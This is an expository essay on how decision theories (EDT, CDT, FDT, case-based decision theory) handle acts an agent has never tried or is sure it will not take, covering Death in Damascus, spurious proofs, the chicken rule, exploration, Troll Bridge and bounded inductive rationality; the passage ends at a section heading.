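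Spohn is mostly right about EDT. The agent needs P(x|a), and Ramsey had already remarked that a person can have a degree of belief in p given q without a definite degree of belief in q. Rabinowicz likewise allows an agent to have these conditional probabilities without having probabilities for the acts.

The statistician Leonard Savage built a decision theory in which the question does not come up. In his framework, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. Suppose the walker's new hybrid berry is either harmless or toxic. Eating it is the function that assigns a good meal to the first state and illness to the second, and leaving it is the function that assigns hunger to both. The agent assigns probabilities only to states and utilities only to outcomes, then uses these to calculate the expected utility of each act. If the walker is 70 per cent confident that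 the berry is harmless, she has all the probabilities she needs, and the theory does not include a probability that she will eat it.

Levi stresses that this restriction applies to a particular decision problem and is not a claim about what acts are. The same proposition could be an act in one problem and a state in another, so the walker's friend could assign a probability to the walker eating the berry. The restriction has two drawbacks. First, Savage's agent must know which outcome each act would have in each state, so uncertainty about the effects of an untried option has to be represented in the states. Second, the states must be probabilistically independent of the acts. This is reasonable for the berry, whose chemistry doesn't depend on whether the walker is about to eat it, but it fails when someone has predicted the choice.

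On Joyce's view, CDT does not force an agent to predict her own acts either, since she can have a view about K instead. He thinks act probabilities help explain how a decision comes about but do not justify it, and that it would be absurd to treat being likely to do something as a reason for doing it. An agent who becomes more confident that she will decide on A thereby gains evidence that she will, because such beliefs tend to be self-fulfilling. Liu and Price think Joyce is closer to Levi than he supposes, since Joyce also says that a deliberating agent may ignore earlier evidence about what she will do.

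An agent can nevertheless acquire an act probability without meaning to. If K is more likely given a than given the alternative, then

P(a) = [P(K) − P(K|not a)] / [P(K|a) − P(K|not a)].

In Newcomb's problem with the 95 per cent predictor, an agent who thinks the opaque box is full with probability 0.14 is committed to a probability of (0.14 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.1 that it will take one box. Hájek concludes that CDT does require act probabilities when acts and causal hypotheses are correlated. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem, as usually stated, is not a proper decision problem. The disagreement doesn't affect what a CDT agent does here, since it takes both boxes either way, but it does matter in some other problems.

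### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the best-known case of decision instability in 1978, and Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, quotes their version. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo and dies there, because Death's appointment book already placed him in Aleppo. The book is drawn up weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions of where each person will be.

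Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give the problem numbers. The man values his life at $1,000, fleeing costs $1, and Death's predictions are perfect. Let p be the man's probability that he will stay. It is then also his probability that Death will be in Damascus, and the CDT values are

EU(stay) = 1,000 × (1 − p)

EU(flee) = 1,000 × p − 1.

If he starts out 90 per cent confident that he will stay, staying is worth 100 and fleeing 899. But when he notices that he prefers to flee, he has reason to think he will flee and that Death will therefore be in Aleppo, which makes fleeing less attractive.

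Joyce uses a model of this process from Brian Skyrms. At each step the agent multiplies the probability of each act by its expected utility, then divides by the acts' average expected utility, weighted by their current probabilities. Acts that are better than average become more probable. The rule works only with positive utilities, so we add 1,000 to every outcome, which doesn't change the man's preferences. His probability of staying then falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 1,100/1,179.9, or about 0.839, and he calculates again. The table gives the values on the original scale.

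| Step | P(stay) | EU(stay) | EU(flee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 100 | 899 |
| 1 | 0.839 | 161 | 838 |
| 2 | 0.767 | 233 | 766 |
| 3 | 0.697 | 303 | 696 |
| 4 | 0.639 | 361 | 638 |
| Limit | 0.5005 | 499.5 | 499.5 |

The process stops at 0.5005, where the two acts are equally good and he has no reason to revise further. The constant affects only how fast he gets there. Without it, the first step would have taken him straight to 0.5003. Armendt notes that an agent who revises in separate steps may swing back and forth between the cities for a while, while one who revises continuously settles without swinging.

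Joyce argues that the man should keep deliberating even though fleeing looked much better at the start, because, as in Murder Lesion, an agent should act on its evaluation only once its beliefs include all the available evidence about what the acts would cause. The figures of 100 and 899 do not account for the man's preference for fleeing, which is evidence about where Death will be. In Newcomb's problem the corresponding evidence cannot change the ranking of the acts, so the agent does not need to keep deliberating.

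Causal decision theorists disagree about what the man should do at the end. Joyce thinks he may go to either city. Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT settles only what he should believe. Soares and Levinstein assume that he tosses a mental coin with a 0.5005 chance of staying, and note that he dies whichever way it lands. An EDT agent needs no act probability here. It expects to die whichever act it conditions on, and fleeing costs $1, so it stays. An FDT agent also stays, because Death will have predicted whatever its decision procedure outputs.

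Schwarz doubts that deliberating to a balance point is always wise. He imagines that Death predicts correctly only 60 per cent of the time, but that Death's sister will kill the man at once if he ends up unsure what he will do. It seems the man should just choose a city. Yet neither choice is *ratifiable*, meaning that neither still looks best once he is sure he will make it.

### When there are no past choices to go on

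Hájek lists three kinds of evidence that an agent has about its own choice: what it chose in similar situations, what similar people chose, and its own volition. An agent that has never faced a comparable choice lacks the first kind, and if nobody has faced one, it lacks the second as well. This is a larger loss for an onlooker, such as a friend or an AI system's developer, who has to predict the choice from outside. The agent can still weigh its reasons, which, according to Liu and Price, is how it normally comes to know what it will do.

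An agent can sometimes use its reasons alone to assign a probability to an option it has never tried. The man in Damascus may never have fled from anything before. Whether he starts out 20 or 90 per cent confident that he will stay, he should end up at 0.5005, because that figure depends only on what he wants and on how well Death predicts. He does need evidence of Death's accuracy, which could come from Death's past predictions about other people.

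The climber is in a harder position. If many people had attempted the face, she could learn from them what share of those who attempt it are reckless, without assigning a probability to her own act. Since nobody has, she has to work it out from her prior belief about her temperament and the ratio of nine to one. On the original numbers, her probability of being reckless is 0.5 overall, 0.9 if she attempts the face, and about 0.456 if she takes the familiar route. By the formula above, she must then assign a probability of about 10 per cent to making the attempt. She can obey the strong thesis by not assigning the third probability, but she can apply EDT without it only because the familiar route is worth 0.4 whatever her temperament.

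An agent's reasons can also fail to determine his choice, which then depends on the probabilities he starts with. Suppose a benefactor instead of Death has predicted the man's movements perfectly, and will be waiting with $1,000 in the city she predicted. Going to Aleppo still costs $1. If p is his probability that he will stay, CDT now values staying at 1,000p and going to Aleppo at 1,000 × (1 − p) − 1, so whichever act he expects to perform tends to look better. If he starts with p above 0.4995, deliberation makes him more and more confident that he will stay, and he ends up with $1,000. If he starts below it, he becomes convinced that he will go to Aleppo, and he ends up with $999.

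An experienced traveller could base his starting probability on past journeys. Someone who has never left Damascus might start by assigning equal probabilities to staying and going, so p = 0.5 and he stays. But if he counts the north and south roads to Aleppo as separate options, equal probabilities give p = 1/3, and he goes. An EDT agent avoids this difficulty because it compares $1,000 given that it stays with $999 given that it goes, so it stays whatever its starting probability.

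## Options the agent is sure it will not take

An EDT agent choosing between Damascus and Aleppo can ignore the probabilities it initially assigns to its options unless one probability is 0. If the man is certain he will go to Aleppo, the probability that he stays in Damascus is 0, and so is the probability that he stays and collects the benefactor's $1,000. His probability of getting the money if he stays is therefore 0/0, which is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares have the EDT agent ignore such options, so it considers only Aleppo, goes there as it was certain it would, and ends up with $999. Similarly, an EDT agent that is certain it will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem does so, although it would take only one if it had the slightest doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn with the general point that a suitably extreme prior can make an EDT agent do anything, whatever it knows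 about the world.

People are rarely certain that they will not take an option, but an agent that knows itself well might be. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers a deterministic program in a deterministic world. An accurate enough description of that world gives probability 0 to every act except the one the program will take. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) adds that standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. What a program outputs is a logical truth about its code, so an ideal reasoner that knows its own code already knows what it will do.

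If the act probability is slightly above 0, the ratio is defined but unreliable. Suppose the walker who promised her blueberries to a friend gives herself one chance in a thousand of eating any, and the correct joint probability that she eats one and falls ill is 0.0002. Her chance of illness if she eats is then 0.0002/0.001 = 0.2. If she overestimates the joint probability by 0.0005, she gets 0.0007/0.001 = 0.7, which is too high by 0.5. If she were 50 per cent likely to eat, the same overestimate would change the answer by only 0.001. *Musings on Exploration*, a post about decision theory for learning agents, cites a theorem that extends this to estimates made with limited computing power.

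The walker can avoid the division because her experience of blueberries gives her an outcome model directly. The division is a problem for an agent that has only a joint distribution and must derive its outcome model from it.

CDT can have the same problem, even though it does not condition causal hypotheses on the act. Where a causal hypothesis K leaves the outcome to chance, the agent still needs P(x|K & a), and the ratio for that is 0/0 when P(a) is 0. The usual way around this is to draw a causal graph, set the act directly and work out what changes downstream. Soares and Fallenstein object that the graph has to treat the act as a single basic event, although it arises from many transistors or neurons. A graph that omits the transistors might not show that one option takes more computation and could make the machine overheat.

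### The cosmic ray

Making the agent slightly uncertain about its act avoids dividing zero by zero, but the conditional probability may still be a bad guide. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with an agent that will take its best option only if a cosmic ray strikes its circuits. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent chooses between two paths. To add numbers, suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10. One time in a million, a cosmic ray damages the agent, which then picks a path at random and goes on to do harm worth −100. Otherwise it always goes left.

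If this agent conditions on going right, it becomes certain that it is damaged, so the right path is worth 10 − 100 = −90. The left path is worth almost exactly 5, so EDT recommends it. But if the agent were in the habit of going right when undamaged, going right would be almost no evidence of damage. The right path would then be worth just under 10 and the left path −95. Under EDT, either habit looks correct to an agent that has it, so an agent in the habit of going left has no reason to change, even though that habit is worse. CDT recommends the right path in both cases, because the choice of path does not affect whether a cosmic ray has struck.

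The agent's refusal to go right is harder for an evidentialist to accept than the climber's case. A reckless climber is reckless whatever she concludes about the rock face, and her recklessness would endanger her on it. But going right is a sign of damage only because the undamaged agent refuses to do it, and it refuses only because going right is a sign of damage.

### Five dollars or ten

In Demski and Garrabrant's main example, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Its program searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, it finds such a proof and the agent takes the $5. This is surprising because the agent gets whichever bill it takes, so one would expect no such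 proof to exist.

Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It does not take the $10. In formal logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's logic can prove this whole conditional.
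5. Löb's theorem says that a system which can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. So a proof of S exists, the agent finds it, and it takes the $5.

Every step is valid. The agent's belief about the $10 is true in the formal sense, but only because the agent leaves the $10 alone. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of argument a *spurious proof*. They also consider an agent that looks for any proof of what each bill would bring, then takes whichever bill the proof favours. If it looks for short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the sensible proof is very short. But someone could rewrite the program for the world so that it behaves identically and is harder to analyse. This would lengthen the sensible proof but barely lengthen the spurious one, which would then be the shortest.

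People can hold equally strange beliefs about options they reject. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent choosing between $1 and $100. If she took the $1, she would probably have had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a person choosing between $5 and $10 thinks she would have to be blind to take the $5. This belief does her no harm, because she is right to take the $10. The formal agent's strange belief is about the better option, and it stops the agent from finding out that the belief is wrong.

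A learning agent can make the same mistake indefinitely. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm, called a *logical inductor*, that assigns probabilities to logical statements and improves them over time. It works like a market in which traders bet on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. Suppose an agent faces the two bills every day and takes whichever the market values more. A trader who starts with most of the money bets that the $10 will prove worthless if the agent takes it. The market therefore values the $10 at nothing, and the agent takes the $5. Bets on what happens if the agent takes the $10 are void on days when it doesn't, so the trader gets its stake back and can repeat the bet every day, and the agent never takes the $10.

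### Defining the missing probability

One response to 0/0 is to stop defining conditional probability as a ratio. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, reports that some philosophers, Hájek prominently among them, take conditional probability as the basic notion. The ratio formula then follows wherever the division is possible. A conditional probability of this kind is known as a *Popper function*. Leitgeb (2009), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals*, lists its axioms, of which the important one here is

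P(X & Y|Z) = P(X|Z) · P(Y|X & Z).

If Z is something certain, X is the act a and Y is the outcome x, this becomes P(a & x) = P(a) · P(x|a). When P(a) is above 0, dividing by it gives the usual ratio. When P(a) is 0, the equation becomes 0 = 0 · P(x|a), which is true whatever number P(x|a) is.

This works for the walker who is certain she will not eat the blueberries. Based on all the blueberries she has eaten before, she can assign a probability of 0.999 to these being harmless if she eats them. But the axioms would also allow her to assign 0.001, and they would allow the agent with the two bills to be certain of getting nothing if it took the $10. A Popper function can represent a belief about an act of probability 0, but the agent must get the content of that belief from somewhere else.

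The axioms are even less help to an agent that has deduced its act from its own code. "I take the $10" is a contradiction to such an agent. The axioms require P(X|X) = 1 even when X is a contradiction, and the multiplication axiom then gives every statement a probability of 1 conditional on X. Conditional on taking the $10, the agent would be certain of getting both $10 and nothing. Popper functions are useful for acts that the agent is sure it won't take but that remain logically possible.

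### Taking the act one can prove one will not take

An agent can also avoid the problem by making sure it never knows its own act in advance. Under the *chicken rule*, it first looks for a proof that it will not take some option, and if it finds one, it takes that option immediately. Taking the option would make the proof's conclusion false, so an agent with consistent logic will never find such a proof.

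The rule still blocks the spurious proof of S. Step 3 relied on the fact that an agent with a proof of S does not take the $10. Under the chicken rule, the agent might take the $10 because it has proved that it won't. The agent's logic cannot prove that this won't happen, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The protection covers only the agent's reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that starts with the best outcome and works down until it finds an option that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. An option that is provably not taken provably leads to every outcome, including the best, so the procedure would select it, much as the chicken rule would. When the procedure chooses for itself, consistency again prevents this. But they also apply it to a different program that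 always outputs Low, where High would earn 3, Med 2 and Low 1. Since the program provably never outputs Med, the procedure can prove that outputting Med would earn 3, and it may recommend Med over High.

### Exploring at random

The chicken rule stops the agent from proving that it won't take an option, but gives no information about what would happen if it did. *Exploration* provides that information by making the agent sometimes take the option. If the agent with the two bills picks one at random on 1 per cent of days, it will sometimes take the $10. On those days, the rich trader loses its bets that the $10 is worthless. Eventually the trader can no longer hold the price down, and the agent learns to take the $10 on days when it isn't exploring.

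Demski and Garrabrant also require that the agent be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat exploration days as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary ones. They suggest having the agent do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do, which is the chicken rule with a small positive threshold instead of 0.

Random exploration shows an agent only what happens when it acts unexpectedly. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, but may be unable to foresee a random theft, or may excuse it as a one-off. An agent that steals only when exploring will therefore find that stealing is profitable. If it then makes a habit of stealing, interviewers will see the habit and won't hire it. Its record of random thefts is accurate, but doesn't show the results of stealing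 as a policy.

A predictor that does foresee exploration causes a different problem. *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a post comparing several decision theories, uses a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The small box contains $100. The predictor first simulates the agent facing two full boxes, perfectly reproducing even its random exploration. It puts $1,000 in the real large box only if the simulated agent takes that box alone. The real agent therefore never takes both boxes when the large one is full, however often it explores, so a logical inductor may believe anything about what would happen if it did. A rich trader can make the agent plan to take both boxes or only the large one. The post suggests that the agent could learn from rounds in which its code would have taken both boxes, since it can see that the large box is empty in those rounds. Its author did not have a working algorithm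 for this and has since stopped endorsing the whole approach.

### Letting simpler agents explore

The exploration could also happen inside a simpler version of the agent. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes *early exploration*, in which an early stage of a logical inductor determines whether to explore, so that a predictor can work out the decision too. But later stages can also work it out, and once they establish that the agent is not exploring, they again assign probability 0 to the unwanted act.

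A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* suggests a more hopeful version, in which a very large mind choosing between the two bills could simulate a slightly smaller mind making the same choice, see what it earns, and apply the lesson to itself. This would help even with a choice the agent makes only once. It would also spread the risk, since few agents in the sequence would explore in any given problem. The post's author replies that in the standard formulation each agent still explores infinitely often over its lifetime, however much it learns from others.

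In both versions, the agent has to assume that what happened to the simpler agent would also happen to it. This assumption is easy to accept when the choice is between two bills on a table. It is harder to accept in the security guard's case, because the result depends on how well other people can predict the agent, and a simpler agent is easier to predict.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule and random exploration both have the agent take an act for a reason other than its merits. The Troll Bridge problem penalises this. An agent can stay on its side of a river, which is worth 0.5, or try to cross a bridge, which is worth 1 if it crosses safely. If the agent crosses because of its exploration step, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

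Unsurprisingly, an agent that learns only from rewards can fail here. If it initially values crossing at 0.4, it stays except when exploring. Whenever it explores by crossing, the bridge explodes and its estimate falls towards 0. If it starts at 0.6, it crosses on purpose, gets a reward of 1 and keeps crossing. The outcome depends on its initial estimate, just as it depended on the traveller's starting probability when he had a benefactor.

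*Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, shows that an agent that also reasons about its own code fails regardless of its initial guess. This agent crosses if P(cross) is 0, stays if P(stay) is 0, and otherwise takes the option with the higher expected utility, staying if they are equal. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent's reason for crossing is that P(cross) is 0. The argument, using the payoffs above, is as follows.

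1. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields 0, and suppose it crosses anyway.
2. It values crossing at 0 and staying at 0.5, so it isn't crossing because that looks better. It must be crossing because P(cross) is 0.
3. So the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield 0.
4. So if the agent can prove that crossing yields 0, then crossing yields 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing yields 0.

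The agent stays, certain that the bridge would have exploded. It would stay however small the penalty, as long as an exploded bridge is worth less than staying. If an exploded bridge were worth 0.4999, crossing would risk 0.0001 to gain 0.5, so an agent with even slight confidence in its own logic should cross. But the proof makes the agent certain of the explosion, so it stays. The post also describes a logical inductor that faces the problem repeatedly. It may cross safely for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is sound, until it notices the proof and stops crossing.

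*Musings on Exploration* calls Troll Bridge an unfair test because the troll sabotages randomised experiments, which are how anyone learns what causes what. Nearly every method of exploring has some recognisable sign that a troll could be made to respond to, whether the method deliberately overestimates options it has seldom tried or adds a bonus for the information an option would provide. According to the post, even a person might never learn to cross if the bridge exploded whenever she thought "I feel like doing something unusual".

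That is a good defence of an agent that learns only from rewards. *Troll Bridge* accepts that such an agent does nothing wrong by avoiding a fire that burns it every time it touches it. The defence is weaker for the agent that reasons about its code, because that agent can become certain of an explosion after a long run of safe crossings. One commenter still thinks its reasoning is sane, because it would cross only if it had proved something that only an inconsistent logic could prove, so it had better stay. The reply compares this to chess, where a player has to work out where a move leads before judging whether it would be mad to play it. If she assumes that only a mad version of herself would play the move, and that this version would also blunder for the rest of the game, she may reject a good move only because she never plays it, which is the mistake the agent with the cosmic ray made.

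The chicken rule protects the agent from spurious proofs about the $10, but exposes it to the one in Troll Bridge. The post discusses giving up the rule, but describes the proofs the rule blocks as a much more common problem and offers no other way to block them.

### When a mistake is irreversible

The most practical objection to exploration is that some acts can be taken only once. *Musings on Exploration* lists launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards when close to the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random digits. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exploring a fatal option at each choice, its chance of surviving a thousand choices is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of surviving five thousand is under 1 per cent.

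Exploring less often over time does not necessarily help. If the agent takes the fatal option at its tth choice with probability 1/(t + 1), its chance of surviving n choices is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards 0. If the probabilities fall fast enough to give it a positive chance of surviving forever, their sum is finite, so it will almost surely explore only finitely many times. It could then keep a false belief about a harmless option that it explored at the same rate.

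Two works on reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) prove results of this kind about *asymptotically optimal* agents, which in any environment of some broad class eventually do as well as possible from wherever they have ended up. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that such an agent has to explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure, so an agent either gets caught or isn't asymptotically optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) similarly concludes that agents that explore this thoroughly end up destroyed or incapacitated.

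*Musings on Exploration* proposes that an agent should explore only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring. Suppose a familiar option pays 0.5 in every round, while an untried one pays 1 in every round with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.8. With ten rounds left, never trying the new option yields 5. Trying it once and then keeping the better option yields (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 4.5) = 5.6 on average, so the agent should try it. With one round left, trying it yields only 0.2 on average, less than the familiar option's 0.5. Now suppose the 0.8 is split into a 0.5 probability that the untried option pays nothing and a 0.3 probability that it also ends all further rewards. Trying it with ten rounds left then yields (0.2 × 10) + (0.5 × 4.5) = 4.25 on average, so the agent should not try it.

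AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, weighs exploration in this way. It may stop exploring for good, which *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* describes as reasonable given the dangers. But the calculation depends on the probabilities the agent already assigns to the untried option's outcomes. An agent that is certain under its prior that any change of routine ends in disaster will never try anything new, and so will never discover that its prior was wrong.

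*Musings on Exploration* predicts that agents will escape most such errors through indirect evidence. People can learn about large nuclear explosions from small tests, and about a dangerous particle accelerator from experiments at lower energies. Before an agent has much evidence, it could let a human decide whenever it suspects a trap. This helps only if the human knows more about the option than the agent does.

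A commenter objects that two theories may agree about everything observed so far and differ only about what an irreversible act would do. The commenter concludes that no agent can be sure of surviving every such case, and that the best anyone can design is an agent that chooses well by its own beliefs. If one act leads to heaven with probability 0.7 and hell with probability 0.3, and the only alternative is an even chance of each, the agent should take the first act even though it may be fatal. This seems right, and it means that the agent depends entirely on the quality of its outcome model when an act is irreversible, because it cannot try the act and then correct the model.

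### Testing every hypothesis

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, develop a theory of learning that does not need probabilities for untaken acts. Their agent faces an endless sequence of decision problems and gets a reward between 0 and 1 in each. It considers a large set of hypotheses, such as all those a computer can evaluate within some time limit. In every round, each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent makes its own choice and its own estimate. The theory imposes two requirements:

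- The agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Applying these requirements to the two bills involves no conditional probabilities. The $5 is worth 0.5 and the $10 is worth 1. An agent that always takes the $5 and estimates 0.5 is rejecting a hypothesis that recommends the $10 with a promised reward of 1, so it has to test that hypothesis. Every test yields exactly 1, so the shortfall stays at 0 and the agent may reject the hypothesis only finitely often. From some round onwards, its estimate must therefore be 1. By the first requirement, its average reward must then approach 1 as well, which is possible only if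 it takes the $10 in nearly every round.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids up to the reward it promises, as far as its wealth allows. The winner chooses the act, pays what it promised and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small regular allowance, so one that has lost everything can eventually afford another test.

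An agent of this kind provably needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, but only slightly more. If some option guarantees at least a certain reward in every round, and the agent can identify that option efficiently, its average reward will eventually be at least that high. Likewise, for options whose payoffs the agent cannot predict, such as bets on remote digits of π, its average reward will eventually be at least the option's average payoff. Two such agents playing a game against each other can also settle into almost any pattern that gives both of them more than they could secure alone, including cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent learns from tests in which a predictor may have foreseen its choice, and it usually chooses as EDT recommends. In Newcomb's problem, for example, it learns to take one box.

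All of these results concern the long run. An agent could choose absurdly a million times and still satisfy both requirements, as long as it eventually learned. Learning could be very slow in the auction. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(n · i²) in round n. The hypothesis that favours the $10 must save more than 0.5 to win its first auction against a hypothesis that always bids 0.5 for the $5. This takes about 50 rounds if it is third on the list and about 3 × 10²¹ rounds if it is tenth. A different allowance would change these figures, but some hypotheses would still need a very large number of rounds, because the total allowance in each round is finite and the list of hypotheses may be endless.

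This theory offers almost no help to the climber, who may encounter her rock face only once. Following it is also no safer than exploring at random. The agent considers only the reward in the current round, not how its choice affects later rounds. The guarantees assume that the good option remains available in every round, so they would not apply if a test destroyed the agent's other options.

### Outputs that a procedure does not return

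An FDT agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure returned a particular output, and does not need to find the probability of an outcome given a physical act. But if a deterministic procedure returns "take the $10" for a given input, it is logically impossible for it to return anything else for that input. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a correct calculator, which gives 7336 for 6288 + 1048 in every possible world. To evaluate taking the $5, the agent therefore has to consider what would follow if something logically impossible were true. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of how to reason this way.

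Conditioning on the output of the agent's procedure, as EDT conditions on the act, would require a formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences, and Soares and Fallenstein say that nobody has one. They also expect this approach to bring back EDT's trouble with acts of probability 0. Asking what would happen if the agent used a different procedure doesn't help either. Newcomb's predictor has modelled the procedure the agent actually uses, so the agent would still have to imagine the predictor modelling that procedure as if it behaved differently.

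Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give the FDT agent a graph of what depends on what, including what depends on the output of its decision procedure. The agent sets that output by hand and follows the arrows, as a CDT agent does with its act. The graph for the two bills is trivial, and setting the output to "$10" gives the agent $10 even if it already knows that it will take the $5. Neither the division by 0 nor the spurious proof arises, because the agent is given the outcome model as part of the graph.

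The graph is much harder to specify when other people or programs respond to the agent. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma who copies the agent's choice 80 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The graph should connect the two choices, but an agent that looked only for exact copies of its procedure would miss the connection. It might also miss an exact copy written in a different programming language. They also ask which laws of logic are supposed to fail when a program returns something it doesn't return, and how this affects every other program. They doubt that there is any fact about what would happen if a program that always outputs Low "chose" High, and such a program may be no more of an agent than a rock with "Low" written on it.

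Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This answer is fair for an agent that has not yet worked out its own output, since it is as uncertain as the mathematician. It is less convincing once the agent knows its output. A mathematician who has proved a conjecture no longer needs a probability for what would follow if it were false, but the agent still does, because it cannot tell whether it was right to reject the other option without some idea of where that option would have led.

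## Predicting an untried option from similar ones

An agent can predict the result of an untried option from the known results of similar ones. The walker who finds a new hybrid berry can compare it with berries she knows, and her prediction then depends on which of them she counts as similar, and how similar. Economists and computer scientists have built formal methods for this kind of prediction, all of which need an assumption about similarity that the agent's records cannot fully test.

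### Choosing by remembered cases

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced case-based decision theory in 1995, in *Case-Based Decision Theory*. The agent in this theory has no probabilities and doesn't need to imagine what might happen. It has a memory of cases, each made up of a problem q, the act a that the agent took and the result r. A similarity function s(p, q) measures, from 0 to 1, how closely an earlier problem q resembles the present problem p. The agent takes the act with the highest score

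U(a) = Σ s(p, q) · u(r), summed over the remembered cases in which it took a,

where u(r) is the utility of the result. If the agent has never taken a, there is nothing to add up and the score is 0. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, interpret this zero as the agent's *aspiration level*, the utility it hopes to get. If we write the aspiration level explicitly as H, the score becomes

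U(a) = Σ s(p, q) · [u(r) − H],

and an untried act still scores 0.

Suppose a diner has eaten at an Italian restaurant on three evenings just like this one, and each meal was worth 6 to her. A new restaurant has opened next door. If H is 5, the Italian restaurant scores 3 × (6 − 5) = 3 and the new one scores 0, so she goes back to the Italian. Each further meal like these raises its score by 1, so she will never try the new restaurant, even if a meal there would be worth 10. If H is 7, the Italian scores −3 and she tries the new restaurant, although she knows equally little about it in both cases. If several new restaurants had opened, all would score 0 and she could pick any of them.

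So the zero only determines how dissatisfied the diner must be with the Italian restaurant before she tries something else, and doesn't predict how good the new restaurant will be. Gilboa and Schmeidler accept that such an agent settles for what is good enough, but they show that it can do better in a problem it faces repeatedly if its aspiration level changes in the right way. The level should be "realistic", moving towards the best average result so far. It should also be "ambitious", meaning that the agent sometimes raises it above that average by a fixed amount, more and more rarely but without ever stopping. If the diner's aspiration level were only realistic, it could settle at 6 and she might eat Italian food for life. If she raises it to 7, she tries the new restaurant, and her aspiration level then climbs towards 10.

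Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent using this method will almost surely end up choosing the best options nearly all the time, whatever aspiration level it starts with. The result holds for any finite set of options with fixed payoff distributions of finite mean and variance. But the method is a form of exploration, so it does not help with an act that the agent can take only once.

### Similar acts

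Most people would not treat all new restaurants alike. They would expect more from one whose chef used to cook at a place they loved. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, concede that the default value of zero is implausible for this reason, and change the theory so that the results of one act can count towards the score of another. The similarity function now compares pairs, each made up of a problem and an act:

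U(a) = Σ s((p, a), (q, b)) · u(r), summed over every remembered case (q, b, r).

One of their examples is a woman who could buy a house in a neighbourhood where she once owned another. With invented numbers, suppose her old house, which is not for sale, scored 4 for her. She could also renew the lease on her flat, which scores 1 based on her memories of living there. If buying the new house has a similarity of 0.5 to buying the old one, and her experience of the flat has no bearing on the new house's score, the new house scores 0.5 × 4 = 2 and she buys it. A house in a part of town that resembles nothing she remembers scores 0. In the original theory, both houses would score 0 and she would stay in the flat.

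The aspiration level still matters because she measures these utilities from it. If the old house had fallen short of her aspirations by 4, the new house nearby would score −2, and she would prefer the house in the unfamiliar part of town. An agent therefore favours new acts similar to its old ones if those exceeded its aspirations, and new acts unlike anything it has done if they fell short.

Similarity has to apply to pairs of a situation and an act, because the same act can mean different things in different places. Gilboa and Schmeidler give the example of a driver who keeps to the left in New York, which may resemble keeping to the right in London, since both go against the local rule. They also note that an agent with infinitely many possible acts, such as a seller who can ask any price, has never tried most of them. The seller will still infer something about asking $101 from what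 happened when she asked $100.

The theory leaves open where the similarity numbers come from, but Gilboa and Schmeidler show how to derive them from an agent's preferences, by asking how it would rank its acts if the same past choices had led to other results. Their main condition is additivity. If each of two sets of past results would favour act a over act b, then their sum, result by result, must also favour a. Given this and four other conditions, they prove that the agent ranks acts by the formula above, with an essentially unique similarity function. But that function only describes the agent's own judgements of similarity. Someone who thinks that houses are alike when their front doors are the same colour could meet every condition, just as a bettor can be coherent whether she is 20 or 75 per cent confident in a horse.

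### From scores to probabilities

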